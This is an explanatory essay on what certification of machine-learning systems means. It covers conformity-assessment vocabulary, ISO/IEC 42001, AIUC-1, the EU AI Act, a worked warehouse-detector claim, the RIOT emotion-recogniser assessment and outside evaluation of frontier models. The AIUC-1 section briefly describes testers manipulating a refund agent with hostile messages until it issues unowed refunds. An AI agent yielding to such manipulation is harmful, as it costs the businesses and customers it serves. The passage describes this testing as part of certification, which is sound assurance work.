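# What it means to certify a machine-learning system, and how much a certificate warrants

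## What "certified" means for a machine-learning system

Certification is a formal statement, by a body independent of both maker and user, that something meets requirements set in advance. Makers of machinery, medical devices and protective equipment have long dealt with it. A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes largely from patterns fitted to data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Suppliers of these systems now use the word "certified" too, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

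Suppose three suppliers each sell software that examines camera images from a warehouse truck and reports whether a person is in the way. All three call their software certified.

One kind of certificate is a mathematical proof that, for a particular image, no change below a given size, say two brightness levels out of 255 at every pixel, can alter the software's answer. Researchers call this a robustness certificate and the size of the tolerated change its radius. They compute the radius by analysing the network's arithmetic or from a statistical argument about noisy copies of the image. The guarantee is strict, but it covers only the images for which someone has done the calculation, and it doesn't establish that the answer is right. If the software overlooks a person in the original image, it will overlook the same person in every image within the radius.

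A rival supplier tested its software on 5,000 images with people in them, found that it detected 99.2 per cent, and issued a certificate because this exceeded the company's own target of 99 per cent. A buyer learns something from this about performance on realistic images, which the proof does not cover. But the company chose the images and set the target, and it could have repeated the test without telling anyone if the result had been 98 per cent.

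The remaining supplier holds a certificate from an outside certification body, and a national accreditation body has checked that certifier's competence. The buyer gets an independent decision on whether a published list of requirements was met. The value of that decision depends on what the requirements cover. If they concern documentation and record-keeping, the certificate can be valid even if nobody has measured how often the software misses people.

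None of these three implies either of the others, so ranking them as weak, medium and strong versions of one thing would be a mistake. A careful buyer might want all three.

### Declaration, certification and accreditation

*Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the terms used in certification. It is usually cited as ISO/IEC 17000. Its broadest term is conformity assessment, meaning a demonstration "that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, even one as general as "The software shall be safe". The definitions establish who is making a statement and in what role, but they don't require the statement to be precise.

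An assessment is first-, second- or third-party depending on the assessor's interest in the system and who controls the assessor's work. The provider of a system carries out first-party assessment. A purchaser, or anyone else with a user's interest in the system, carries out second-party assessment. A third-party assessor must be independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the system. If a developer pays a consultant to audit its work and controls what the consultant does, the audit is still first-party. Regulators can be second parties, since ISO/IEC's examples include those who enforce consumer-protection law.

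Once someone has reviewed the evidence and decided that the system meets the requirements, they can issue a statement saying so, called an attestation. An attestation is called a declaration if the provider issues it and certification if a third party does. The exception is a third party's attestation that a testing or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in its operation, which is called accreditation. There is no corresponding term for an attestation by a second party.

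By these definitions, the supplier that tested its own software has made a declaration. Many people would call it self-certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), the standard for suppliers' declarations, deprecates that term because readers could confuse it with the work of a certification body. The robustness proof is evidence, not an attestation. Somebody still has to decide what requirement it satisfies and put their name to that decision.

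A declaration has some value. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the issuer takes responsibility for the system's conformity and must base the declaration on actual assessment results, and the drafters recommend that someone other than the signatory review those results. Sometimes a declaration is all the law requires. Kuch and Kirmes write in *AI Certification* that the EU's AI Act lets providers show that a high-risk system complies either by self-declaration or through assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the purpose. A provider that lawfully self-declares therefore has a compliant product without a certificate.

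### Tests, evaluations and audits

People also use "certified" for activities that only contribute to certification, such as testing. A test measures some characteristic of the system by a set procedure. The result, such as a detection rate of 99.2 per cent, becomes a pass or a fail only when someone compares it with a requirement.

"Evaluation" is a looser word. AI developers use it for running a model on a set of tasks and interpreting the scores, which is internal evaluation when the model is their own. In product certification, the word has a narrower technical sense. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early draft of guidance for AI, leaves undecided whether to use "evaluation" or "assessment". Readers told that a model "underwent evaluation" therefore need to find out what the evaluators did.

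An audit is broader than a test. The auditor gathers information about an object and judges how far it meets requirements set beforehand. The object can be a product, a process or a whole management system, so an auditor may review training records and incident logs and talk to staff without ever running the model.

In the warehouse case, a laboratory might test the detector, an auditor might examine how the supplier collects data and releases updates, and a certification body would review both reports and decide whether to issue the certificate. A separate accreditation body examines the laboratory and the certification body, but does not assess the detector.

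"Verification" and "validation" are also ambiguous. In ISO/IEC usage, verification confirms a claim about something that has already happened, and validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. Machine-learning engineers, however, call the data they use to tune a model a validation set, and computer scientists use "formal verification" to mean a mathematical proof about a model of a system. A certificate that mentions "verification" could therefore refer to any of several quite different pieces of work.

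### The chain behind a certificate

An accredited certificate depends on several organisations. A standards body writes the requirements. A scheme owner, which may be a government, a trade association or the certification body itself, sets which objects the scheme covers and how to assess them. A laboratory, a certification body and an accreditation body are also involved. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, groups the rules for this process into five levels, from those that bind accreditation bodies (level 1) to those that the product or organisation must meet (level 5).

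Four standards govern the assessors:

- ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories. Accreditation under it applies to particular kinds of test, so a laboratory with a good name in electrical safety has no standing, on that account, to test image classifiers.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. Such a body can combine testing, inspection and audit before it decides.
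- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that audit and certify management systems, including those that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI.
- ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation bodies themselves.

The difference between 17065 and 17021-1 matters most to a buyer. A certificate issued under 17065 can be about the detector, while one issued under 17021-1 is about the company that makes it. If a supplier prints the company's certificate on the product's brochure, readers may mistake it for a certificate for the product.

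Agreements between accreditation bodies allow a certificate from one country to count in another. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced at its launch that on 1 January 2026 it had combined the work of the two older international bodies, one for laboratories and one for certifiers, and started its own recognition arrangement. Cross-border recognition is the main point of the system for trade. Kuch and Kirmes, who work at the German accreditation body DAkkS, stress that it spares companies from being assessed again in each market.

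Not every certificate comes from an accredited body. The ISO/IEC 17000 definition of certification requires a third party but does not mention accreditation, although Kuch and Kirmes write that under the standard only an accredited third party may certify. The 2024 ISO/IEC draft lists three ways for a product certification body to show that it meets ISO/IEC 17065: accreditation, assessment by a group of its peers, and the body's own declaration. A certificate can thus come from an independent certifier whose competence nobody else has checked. The buyer should look for the accreditation mark and then check what the accreditation covers.

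Even a flawless chain of accreditation establishes only that the bodies in it are competent and impartial. None of the four standards sets requirements for a person detector or any other AI system. If the requirements used to assess a system are weak, an accredited laboratory and certifier will competently confirm that it meets weak requirements. A working group of academics, auditors and companies raised this worry in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024). The group found that early drafts of AI management standards set out how an organisation should make and carry out decisions, but not whether those decisions should aim at safety, efficiency or profit. It argued that governments have to supply the aim because standards committees lack the legitimacy to choose it.

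### Why learned systems strain the chain

The chain was developed for objects such as plugs and helmets. A standard can fix a plug's dimensions, a laboratory can measure a sample, and later plugs will closely match that sample. Even conventional software fits this pattern badly. CEN-CENELEC report that under the EU's former medical-device rules, assessors expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment, because nobody can test software exhaustively and checks on the finished product gave too little assurance. Machine-learning systems make this problem worse in three ways.

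A machine-learning system's behaviour comes from data. An inspector can read every line of a person detector's code without learning whether it recognises someone in a dark coat, because that depends on millions of numbers fitted to the training images. Under the EU procedure, as CEN-CENELEC describe it, if the training data fall short of the legal requirement, the notified body must refuse the certificate and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Retraining changes the system's behaviour, so the earlier test results do not automatically carry over.

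Nobody can write a full specification either. If engineers could state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a person, they would not need machine learning. Requirements therefore have to be error rates on sampled cases. Someone must choose the measure, the cases and the acceptable rate, and there is no agreement on most of these choices. For example, Kuch and Kirmes write that assessors have no standard threshold for how much bias a dataset may contain or for when a model counts as robust. This work was still at an early stage in 2024. The ISO/IEC draft from that year has a table of 25 properties that a scheme might assess, from accuracy to verifiability, but its columns for assessment methods and reference standards are blank.

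The versions also keep changing. A supplier may patch its detector monthly, which raises the question of when the patched system stops being the one the certifier examined. The 2024 drafters wrote "Not sure how to tackle this" in the clause meant to answer that question, and asked whether scheme owners should simply have to state a rule of their own. The text has since changed. ISO/IEC's 2026 draft of the same framework was open for public comment until 3 November, and DAkkS expects publication in late 2027. The published framework still will not specify how assessors should describe the system they are assessing. A further proposed standard, ISO/IEC's *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment*, is meant to do that. Its proposers complain that current descriptions vary in structure, terminology and detail, which makes results hard to compare.

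One response is to certify the organisation rather than the model. Kuch and Kirmes argue that certification of the management system around a complex neural network is "the only trust anchor available" because assessors cannot predict how the network will behave. They argue that a well-run company will at least monitor the conditions of use and limit the damage. Some commenters on the 2024 ISO/IEC draft rejected this reliance on management systems because an organisation sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, and both may fall short of what outsiders would accept.

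The commenters have the stronger argument, at least where errors can be counted. A laboratory can count how many people a network misses in a well-chosen sample without understanding the network. It lacks an agreed sample and an agreed limit on misses, and a management audit supplies neither. The management system becomes useful after the test, because someone has to notice when the software, the warehouse or the lighting changes.

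Part of the problem may be that suppliers began to advertise AI certificates while committees were still writing the standards. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) draws on interviews that the UK government centre held with experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, since standards and assessment techniques had to come first.

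### The parts of a complete claim

Until those standards exist, each certificate has to define its own claim. Readers can check that claim only if it states the version of the system, the conditions of use, the criterion, the pass threshold, the evidence, the assessor and the date.

The 2024 ISO/IEC draft contains a longer list of what a certificate for an AI system can include. It covers the exact identity of the system, its intended users and uses, the uses it is not intended for, the requirements and their publication dates, the bodies that did the assessment, their accreditation status, and the certificate's issue and expiry dates. The list does not include the measured result or the size of the test. The requirements document may contain a threshold, if the reader can get a copy, but a certificate could include everything on the list without reporting how well the system did.

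Take the claim that the warehouse detector is "certified safe". The table sets it beside an invented claim that has all seven parts.

| Part | "Certified safe" | A complete claim |
|---|---|---|
| Version | None | Detector 3.2, with the identifier of its model file and its alarm setting |
| Conditions | None | Indoor warehouses with normal lighting; trucks below 10 km/h; people standing or walking |
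| Criterion | "Safe", undefined | The detector raises an alarm for any person within 8 metres |
| Threshold | None | A true miss rate below 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence |
| Evidence | None | One miss in 6,000 independently sampled encounters, none of them from the training data |
| Assessor | An unnamed body, if the word is used strictly | A named laboratory and a named certification body, each with accreditation for this work |
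| Date | None | Tests in March 2026; certificate valid for one year or until the version changes |

A reader learns almost nothing from the phrase "certified safe". "Safe" is too vague to be a criterion, since it could refer to collisions, data security or electrical faults. "Certified" should mean that a third party made the decision, but people use the word too loosely for the reader to rely on that.

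The complete claim is less comforting but more useful, because a buyer can see from it what passing allows. One miss in 6,000 encounters is about 0.017 per cent, and the highest true miss rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.08 per cent. That is below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the detector passes. But if a truck meets 200 people a day, a miss rate just under the threshold means roughly one missed person every five days. Whether that is safe depends on the truck's brakes, its driver and the layout of the aisles, which the detector's certifier has not examined.

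## Choosing what is certified and against which standard

The complete claim for the warehouse detector specifies a version, a set of conditions and a criterion. Somebody has to settle these before testing starts by deciding what to certify and which requirements to apply. The applicant often makes both decisions and can make certification much easier by choosing a convenient object or an undemanding standard.

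### The organisation, the model or the system in use

A conformity assessment can cover almost anything. The ISO/IEC definition that CEN-CENELEC reproduce includes products, processes, services, data, designs, claims and persons, in any combination. For machine learning, the practical choice is between certifying the organisation that builds the systems, a model on its own, and a deployed system in its intended use.

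A bare model consists of the numbers fitted in training and a description of how to compute with them. It is easy to assess, because an assessor can identify the file exactly and run it on thousands of images overnight. But the detector people use in a warehouse also contains software that crops and brightens the camera image, a minimum model score that counts as a detection, and a rule for when to sound the alarm.

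These additions can greatly change the error rate. Suppose the model misses a person in 4 per cent of single video frames, and that misses in successive frames are independent. If the alarm sounds when the model finds someone in either of two frames, the detector misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 per cent, of people. If the alarm needs a detection in both frames, which an engineer might prefer in order to cut false alarms, the detector misses 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or nearly 8 per cent. The real gap would be narrower because successive frames resemble one another. Both detectors use the same model file, so a certificate for the file would be the same for both.

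The use matters as much as the surrounding software. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) give an example from the EU's AI Act in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety purposes. In other settings, it classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which means a provider may sell it after meeting a list of requirements. The same model could therefore be part of both a banned product and a lawful one.

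A year earlier, the same researchers had looked for a system on which to try out a certification. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) report that a standalone network was unsuitable because it has no boundary with other software and no users whom an error could affect. They expected an invented use to make a poor trial, so they chose a system that had already been in front of the public.

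An assessor can also draw the boundary too wide. If the certificate covered the whole warehouse truck, the assessor would have to examine the brakes and steering too, and the detector's results would be hard to find in a much larger file. A workable rule is to include whatever helps turn the input into the output that people rely on, such as a check that discards implausible detections, and to leave out components that only act on that output, such as the software that plans the truck's route.

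When a supplier sells access to a model over the internet without handing over the software, the natural thing to certify is the service. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, from Germany's federal office for information security, adds criteria for machine learning to the office's general criteria for cloud computing. The added criteria include robustness, performance, data quality, explainability and bias, and they apply from development through to operation. An auditor reports on the service, and each customer uses the report in its own risk analysis. This division is sensible, since a cloud provider cannot know what every customer will do with the model, but it leaves the customer to judge whether the service suits the job.

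### ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certifiers check

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for organisations. It requires a company to set up, run and continually improve an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records through which it governs its work with AI. The company decides which activities the system covers. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, then selects controls for them, starting from a list in an annex to the standard, and records its selection in a statement of applicability. It also sets objectives, monitors whether it meets them, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

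A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets rules for the bodies that certify companies to 42001. India's accreditation board, NABCB, assesses such bodies with a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, which reproduces many of the standard's clauses. An auditor needs a university-level education or its equivalent, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. The audit team as a whole must understand machine-learning methods, data quality, bias and impact assessment. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

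Those requirements are substantial, but the drafters had to allow for a shortage of experience in such a young profession. For up to two years after the year of publication, a team leader may count three audits of information-security systems in place of three audits of AI management systems.

The NABCB checklist also requires the certification body to make sure that the client's chosen scope includes all significant processes and risks. If the client wants to withhold source code or raw data, the body must decide whether it can audit properly without them. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client grants access. If the client relies on an outside supplier, for instance for computing, the client's risk assessment must also cover that dependency.

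The audit has to establish that the management system is effective, that the company has identified the controls its own risk assessment calls for, and that it has met the objectives it set. None of this produces an error rate. Two makers of person detectors could set different objectives, one to detect 95 per cent of people and the other 99.9 per cent. If each measures its product honestly, meets its objective and keeps good records, both can hold the same certificate, although one product misses fifty times as many people as the other.

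A good auditor might object that 95 per cent reflects a careless risk assessment. That is a safeguard, but the auditor would have to argue from general principles, because a standard for companies in every line of business cannot set a limit on how many people a truck may fail to detect. The auditor may well see measured error rates in the company's files, but the company chose how to measure them, and the certificate does not report them.

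Under ISO/IEC 42006, a 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The general rules for management-system certifiers forbid clients to put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or to use it in any way that people could take as a sign of product conformity. A client may print a sentence on removable packaging saying that the company has a certified management system, if the sentence names the standard and the certifier and does not imply that the product is certified. A supplier that offers a 42001 certificate as proof that its detector works is therefore breaking the rules. Under the same general rules, a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

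A buyer who receives such a certificate should ask for the statement of applicability, whose version number appears on the certificate. It shows which controls the company adopted. The buyer should also check that the certificate's scope includes the team that makes the product, since a large company may have certified a different division.

### Adding tests of the product: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that use a language model and software tools to carry out tasks such as looking up a customer's order and issuing a refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025. It combines requirements for the organisation that sells the agent with technical tests of the agent. Its requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

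Many of the requirements cover written policies, assigned responsibilities and plans for handling failures, which a 42001 auditor would recognize. Others require outsiders to test the agent itself. The testers try to manipulate it with hostile inputs and look for harmful answers, invented facts and tool calls it should not have made. The standard also requires repeat tests while the certificate is valid.

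A certificate of this kind therefore involves evidence about the product's behaviour, which a management audit need not collect. But naming what to test does not settle which result is good enough. Suppose that testers send a refund agent 1,000 manipulative messages and that 12 of them obtain a refund the sender was not owed. That result might be acceptable for a shop selling socks but not for a bank whose agent moves customers' savings. The buyer needs the test report as well as the certificate, to see how many attempts were made and of what kinds, how many succeeded, and how many successes would have led the certifier to refuse.

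### From a legal duty to a criterion

Legislators face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to *Accuracy, Robustness, Cybersecurity*, a draft compliance guide from the company Bauer Group, the provider must define and measure metrics that suit the intended purpose and declare the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold, and it could hardly do so, because it applies both to software that sorts job applications and to software that helps run a power grid.

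An assessor cannot test for "appropriate" performance without a measurable limit. To show that the warehouse detector meets such a duty, a provider would first have to decide which errors count. Missing a person is the obvious one, but false alarms matter too, since drivers who hear one every few minutes may switch the system off. The provider would then have to choose a unit, because a miss rate per video frame differs from a miss rate per encounter with a person, as the two-frame example showed. Next, it would have to specify the range of conditions, such as people within 8 metres under normal lighting. Only then could it propose a limit, say one miss in 1,000 encounters, and defend it using how often trucks meet people and what else would prevent a collision.

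Each of these steps narrows the legal duty, and another engineer could reasonably make a different choice at any of them. A provider can skip this reasoning and still satisfy the duty to declare a figure. Truthfully stating an accuracy of 68 per cent in the instructions for use is enough, but it does not establish whether 68 per cent is appropriate.

Harmonised European standards are supposed to take over part of this work. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them, and the two organisations gave the job to a joint committee, JTC 21. When the committee has finished a standard and the Commission is satisfied with it, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that demonstrates conformity with the standard has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers.

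Under the presumption, a provider that follows the cited standard need not argue separately that it has met the corresponding duty, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. A provider may meet the law in another way, but then it has to prove compliance itself. For a small company without specialist lawyers, this makes a voluntary standard close to compulsory in practice.

JTC 21 missed its original target of 2025. When Autischer and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no provider could yet claim the presumption, however good its assessment was. That has since changed for quality management. According to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineers' portal Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk AI systems. Older guides call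 this standard prEN 18286, the name it had as a draft.

EN 18286 is a process standard that corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A provider that follows it gains no presumption that its product is accurate enough under Article 15, because the presumption covers only what the standard covers. The committee's programme also includes risk management, dataset quality, bias, cybersecurity, and accuracy and robustness, the last drafted as prEN 18229-2. Providers can gain the presumption for accuracy only once the Official Journal cites a standard on accuracy.

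Even when harmonised standards arrive, they are unlikely to specify how accurate a system must be. A standard that covers every kind of high-risk system can set out how providers should choose and measure a metric and what they should document, but, like the Act, it cannot set one accuracy level for both CV sorting and power grids. Autischer and colleagues treat the absence of harmonised standards as a fundamental gap between an assessment like theirs and legal compliance. They are right about the law, but the new standards would not justify a pass mark that a provider had chosen without giving reasons.

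The committees nevertheless have great influence over what the law means in practice, and outsiders find their work hard to follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

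The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that grew out of the Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposals postponed the duties without changing them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and biometrics. The Commission had proposed a later date, in August 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

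### An emotion recogniser that passed at 68 per cent

A provider that has to act before a suitable product standard exists must develop its own criteria. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald describe an example in unusual detail. They studied *RIOT*, an installation by the artist Karen Palmer in which a visitor watches a film about a dangerous riot while a webcam records the visitor's face. Software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the classification determines how the film continues.

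They used the AI Assessment Catalogue that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published in 2023. This long questionnaire covers six dimensions of a system: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, autonomy and control, and safety and security. The assessor first rates how much damage a failure in each dimension could do. Wherever the rating is medium or high, the assessor analyses the risks, derives objectives from them, turns the objectives into criteria, and collects evidence that the system meets them. The damage rating for reliability can never be low, because if it did not matter whether the outputs were right, a random-number generator could replace the system.

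Autischer and colleagues based their first attempt, in 2025, on documents. They assessed only the part of the installation that receives a centred face image and returns an emotion. The original developers had moved on, and nobody had published the exact model used in the installation, so the researchers assumed it was an unaltered network from EmoPy, an open-source toolkit. They concluded that the system was reliable enough for its purpose but needed fuller documentation and robustness tests. They also concluded that fairness could not be certified, because nobody had defined which groups to compare or how.

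For the second attempt, Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the network, tested it, found it inadequate and replaced it with a larger one trained on more varied images. They then went through the catalogue again for reliability and fairness, and concluded that the new system satisfied both. The table shows the main results beside the limits given in the paper.

| Measure | Result | Limit given |
|---|---|---|
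| Accuracy on all test images | 68.19% | At least 60% |
| Average confidence | 78.7% | None |
| Accuracy for women and for men | 69.78% and 66.22% | Gap "acceptable", no figure |
| Largest gap between racial groups | 7.85 points | Gap "acceptable", no figure |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | 45.61% | None; recorded as a known limitation |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.89% | None; blur judged controllable on site |

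The paper does not explain who set the 60 per cent minimum or on what grounds. The figure did not come from Fraunhofer's catalogue, which deliberately omits numerical minimums because a value that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Its example is machine translation, where quality is often scored from 0 to 100 by comparison with a human translation. A German standardisation roadmap had suggested minimum scores of 35 for social-media posts and 45 for medical letters. Fraunhofer expects assessors to set such targets themselves and to justify them by the context of use. The three researchers who had built the system most likely also chose the minimum it had to reach.

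The researchers could easily have tried to justify the 60 per cent threshold. With four emotions, guessing gives about 25 per cent accuracy if the classes are equally common. At 68 per cent, the film takes a wrong turn roughly once in three readings. The researchers could have asked visitors how many wrong turns they would tolerate before the film stopped seeming to respond to them. Without such an argument, a reader can only observe that the threshold lies between the old model's 54 per cent and the new model's 68, and wonder whether anyone recorded it before the tests.

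The figure also means little unless the set of test images is named. The rebuilt old model scored 51.29 per cent on one collection of faces and 60.80 per cent on another. On the second collection alone, the model that the researchers rejected would have passed. The new model's test included an additional collection, so the improvement from 54 to 68 per cent compares scores on different sets of images.

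The minimum applied only to the average, and the system's performance on visitors aged 70 or over was far below it. Autischer and colleagues accept this because they could not find more training images of old people, and because old people are not the installation's main audience. They say the shortfall would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses. Their decision is defensible because the stakes in an art gallery are low, but some visitors are presumably over 70, so the certificate would be misleading unless it stated the exception next to the headline figure. The racial and age categories also call for some caution, because the researchers took them from another program that estimates a person's race, sex and age from a photograph and sometimes gets them wrong.

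The system also did not pass the catalogue as a whole. Autischer and colleagues rated four dimensions as medium risk, which under the catalogue's method means that all four need a full analysis. For lack of time, they analysed only two. They left out data protection, although the installation works by filming people's faces, and also autonomy and control. They call the exercise self-certification and say that it differs from an independent assessment and does not amount to compliance with the AI Act.

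The testing showed that the rebuilt old model's confidence was much lower than its accuracy. A classifier of this type produces a probability for each of the four emotions, and the highest of these is its confidence. The model was right about 54 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was only about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent it would have if it treated all four answers as equally likely. The researchers also computed the entropy of its outputs, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. For four classes the formula is H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄), which gives 0 when one answer has all the probability and ln 4, about 1.386, when each has a quarter. The old model's entropy was 1.38. Nobody could have learned this from the original documentation, which consisted mainly of accuracy figures and tables of which emotions the model confused.

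Autischer and colleagues are too quick to conclude that the old model was not dependable and to count the rise in confidence to 78.7 per cent as a gain in reliability. Confidence is useful when it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. The old model's confidence was much too low for its accuracy. If 78.7 per cent is the average over all test images, the new model's confidence is about ten points too high. Part of the change may come from the training method. The old method rewarded the model for pointing towards the right answer and ignored the size of its outputs, so nothing pushed the probabilities apart. The new method directly rewards high probability on the right answer.

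It is also unclear how closely the network they tested matches the original. According to the documents examined in 2025, the original had 15,640 adjustable parameters. The reconstruction has about 1,700, according to the 2026 paper, though the researchers treat it as equivalent for their purposes. The weakness they found may therefore belong to the reconstruction and not to the software that visitors to *RIOT* encountered. The network that finally passed is a third system, with more than 300,000 parameters. Anyone issuing a certificate would have to specify which of the three it covers.

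The exercise was still worthwhile. To answer the fairness questions, the researchers had to find out who was in their training images, which nobody had recorded, and the reliability questions led them to look beyond accuracy. They recommend the catalogue as a tool for developers preparing for a formal assessment, and their experience supports that. It gives much less support to the claim that a completed questionnaire shows a system is good enough, because whoever fills it in decides what "good enough" means.

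### Process standard, product standard or bespoke criterion

The choice of standard should start from the decision someone will base on the certificate. A hospital, a warehouse and an insurer may all want "a certified system" but need quite different things.

A process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 suits a buyer who is mainly worried about the supplier's future conduct, for instance whether it will retest after each change and report failures. It also suits cases where the legal duty concerns the organisation, as it does under Article 17. It does not suit anyone who needs to know how often a product fails.

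The best option is an existing product standard with a test method, provided it fits the intended use. The buyer should read the standard to check that its test cases resemble that use and that its measure counts the errors that would do the damage. A standard that tests a detector on clear daylight photographs is of little help to a warehouse that operates at night. The buyer should also check whether the standard sets a pass mark. Some product standards specify how to measure performance but leave the acceptable level to the user, and certification to such a standard may mean only that someone measured performance correctly.

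Where no product standard fits, which is still common for AI, the remaining option is a bespoke criterion, written for a single use. A certification body can assess a system against one because any stated need can serve as a requirement. CEN-CENELEC identify ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as the preferred basis for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems, and assessment against a bespoke criterion can follow that standard too. The great advantage of a bespoke criterion is that it covers what the buyer cares about. However, results for different suppliers may not be comparable, meeting the criterion brings no legal presumption of conformity, and the supplier will be tempted to write a criterion its product already meets.

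The emotion recogniser example suggests how to limit that temptation. The people whom errors would harm should have a say in the criterion. Before anyone sees a result, the parties should fix the measure, the test images, the limit and any groups that need separate limits. They should also publish their reasons for the limit, though finding a defensible one is a separate problem.

Organisations can start from existing approaches to certification, three of which Autischer and colleagues compared. They found the Fraunhofer catalogue thorough but slow, with many near-duplicate questions, and so focused on documents that it hardly works for a project consisting only of code. A catalogue by the public audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom groups its questions by topic and may be quicker, but it requires more expertise from the assessor. TÜV Austria,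 a testing and certification company, developed a more technical approach with Johannes Kepler University Linz but has not published the full list of criteria. That should count heavily against it for a buyer, who cannot judge what a pass means without seeing the requirements.

A sensible buyer of the warehouse detector would first ask for a test of the complete detector, including its alarm rule, against a bespoke criterion and in conditions like those in the buyer's own aisles. A management-system certificate would also be useful if the supplier updates the software often. If the budget allows only one, the buyer should pay for the test and have the contract require the supplier to repeat it before installing a new version.

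## Choosing who assesses: the developer, an outside evaluator or an accredited body

A buyer who has chosen a test for the warehouse detector still has to decide whose result to accept. The supplier could run the test itself or pay an outside laboratory to do so. For some systems, a government agency will want to do its own testing. An accredited certification body could also examine the evidence and decide whether to issue a certificate. They might all use the same 6,000 encounters but would have very different powers.

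| | Internal evaluation | Commissioned outside evaluation | Government testing | Accredited audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the criteria | The developer | The developer and the evaluator, by contract | The agency | The authors of the standard; the client proposes the scope |
| Access | Everything the company has | Often no more than a customer has | Negotiated; sometimes includes internal documents | Whatever the certifier needs; it can halt the audit if the client withholds it |
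| Who may publish | The developer | Whoever the contract allows | The agency and the developer, by agreement | The certifier confirms the certificate; the client usually controls the full report |
| Who can refuse a pass | The developer's own managers | The evaluator can withhold approval but cannot stop a release | Nobody, if testing is voluntary; the regulator, if the law requires approval | The certification body |
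| Who answers for errors | The developer | The developer for the product; the evaluator under its contract | The developer for the product; the agency to its government | The developer for the product; the certifier to its accreditation body |

The developer remains responsible for its product, whoever assesses it. A certifier that decides carelessly may lose its accreditation, but it does not take over the developer's responsibility if a certified truck hits someone.

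Commissioned evaluation varies the most. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys outside assessment of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only black-box access: they could send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as any customer can. Developers that offered more access usually did so under confidential, one-off contracts, and they could influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what the evaluator published. Some developers used outside evaluators without naming them. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more auditing, but their account of current practice is unflattering to their own field.

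An evaluation that the developer controls is still first-party, so a buyer who is shown an outside evaluator's report should ask whether the evaluator could have published an unfavourable one.

Government testers have more standing, but they usually cannot block a release. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues note. An American executive order of June 2026 set terms for such early access. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. Fortune (2026) describes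 the scheme as a voluntary collaboration with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Internal evaluation and the system card

Developers of large AI models publish most of their internal evaluations in system cards, reports released with a new model that describe its abilities, its risks and the tests used to assess them. Anthropic has since superseded Claude Opus 4, but the model's May 2025 system card is a good example because it includes a threshold, a test, a decision and a disagreement with an outside evaluator.

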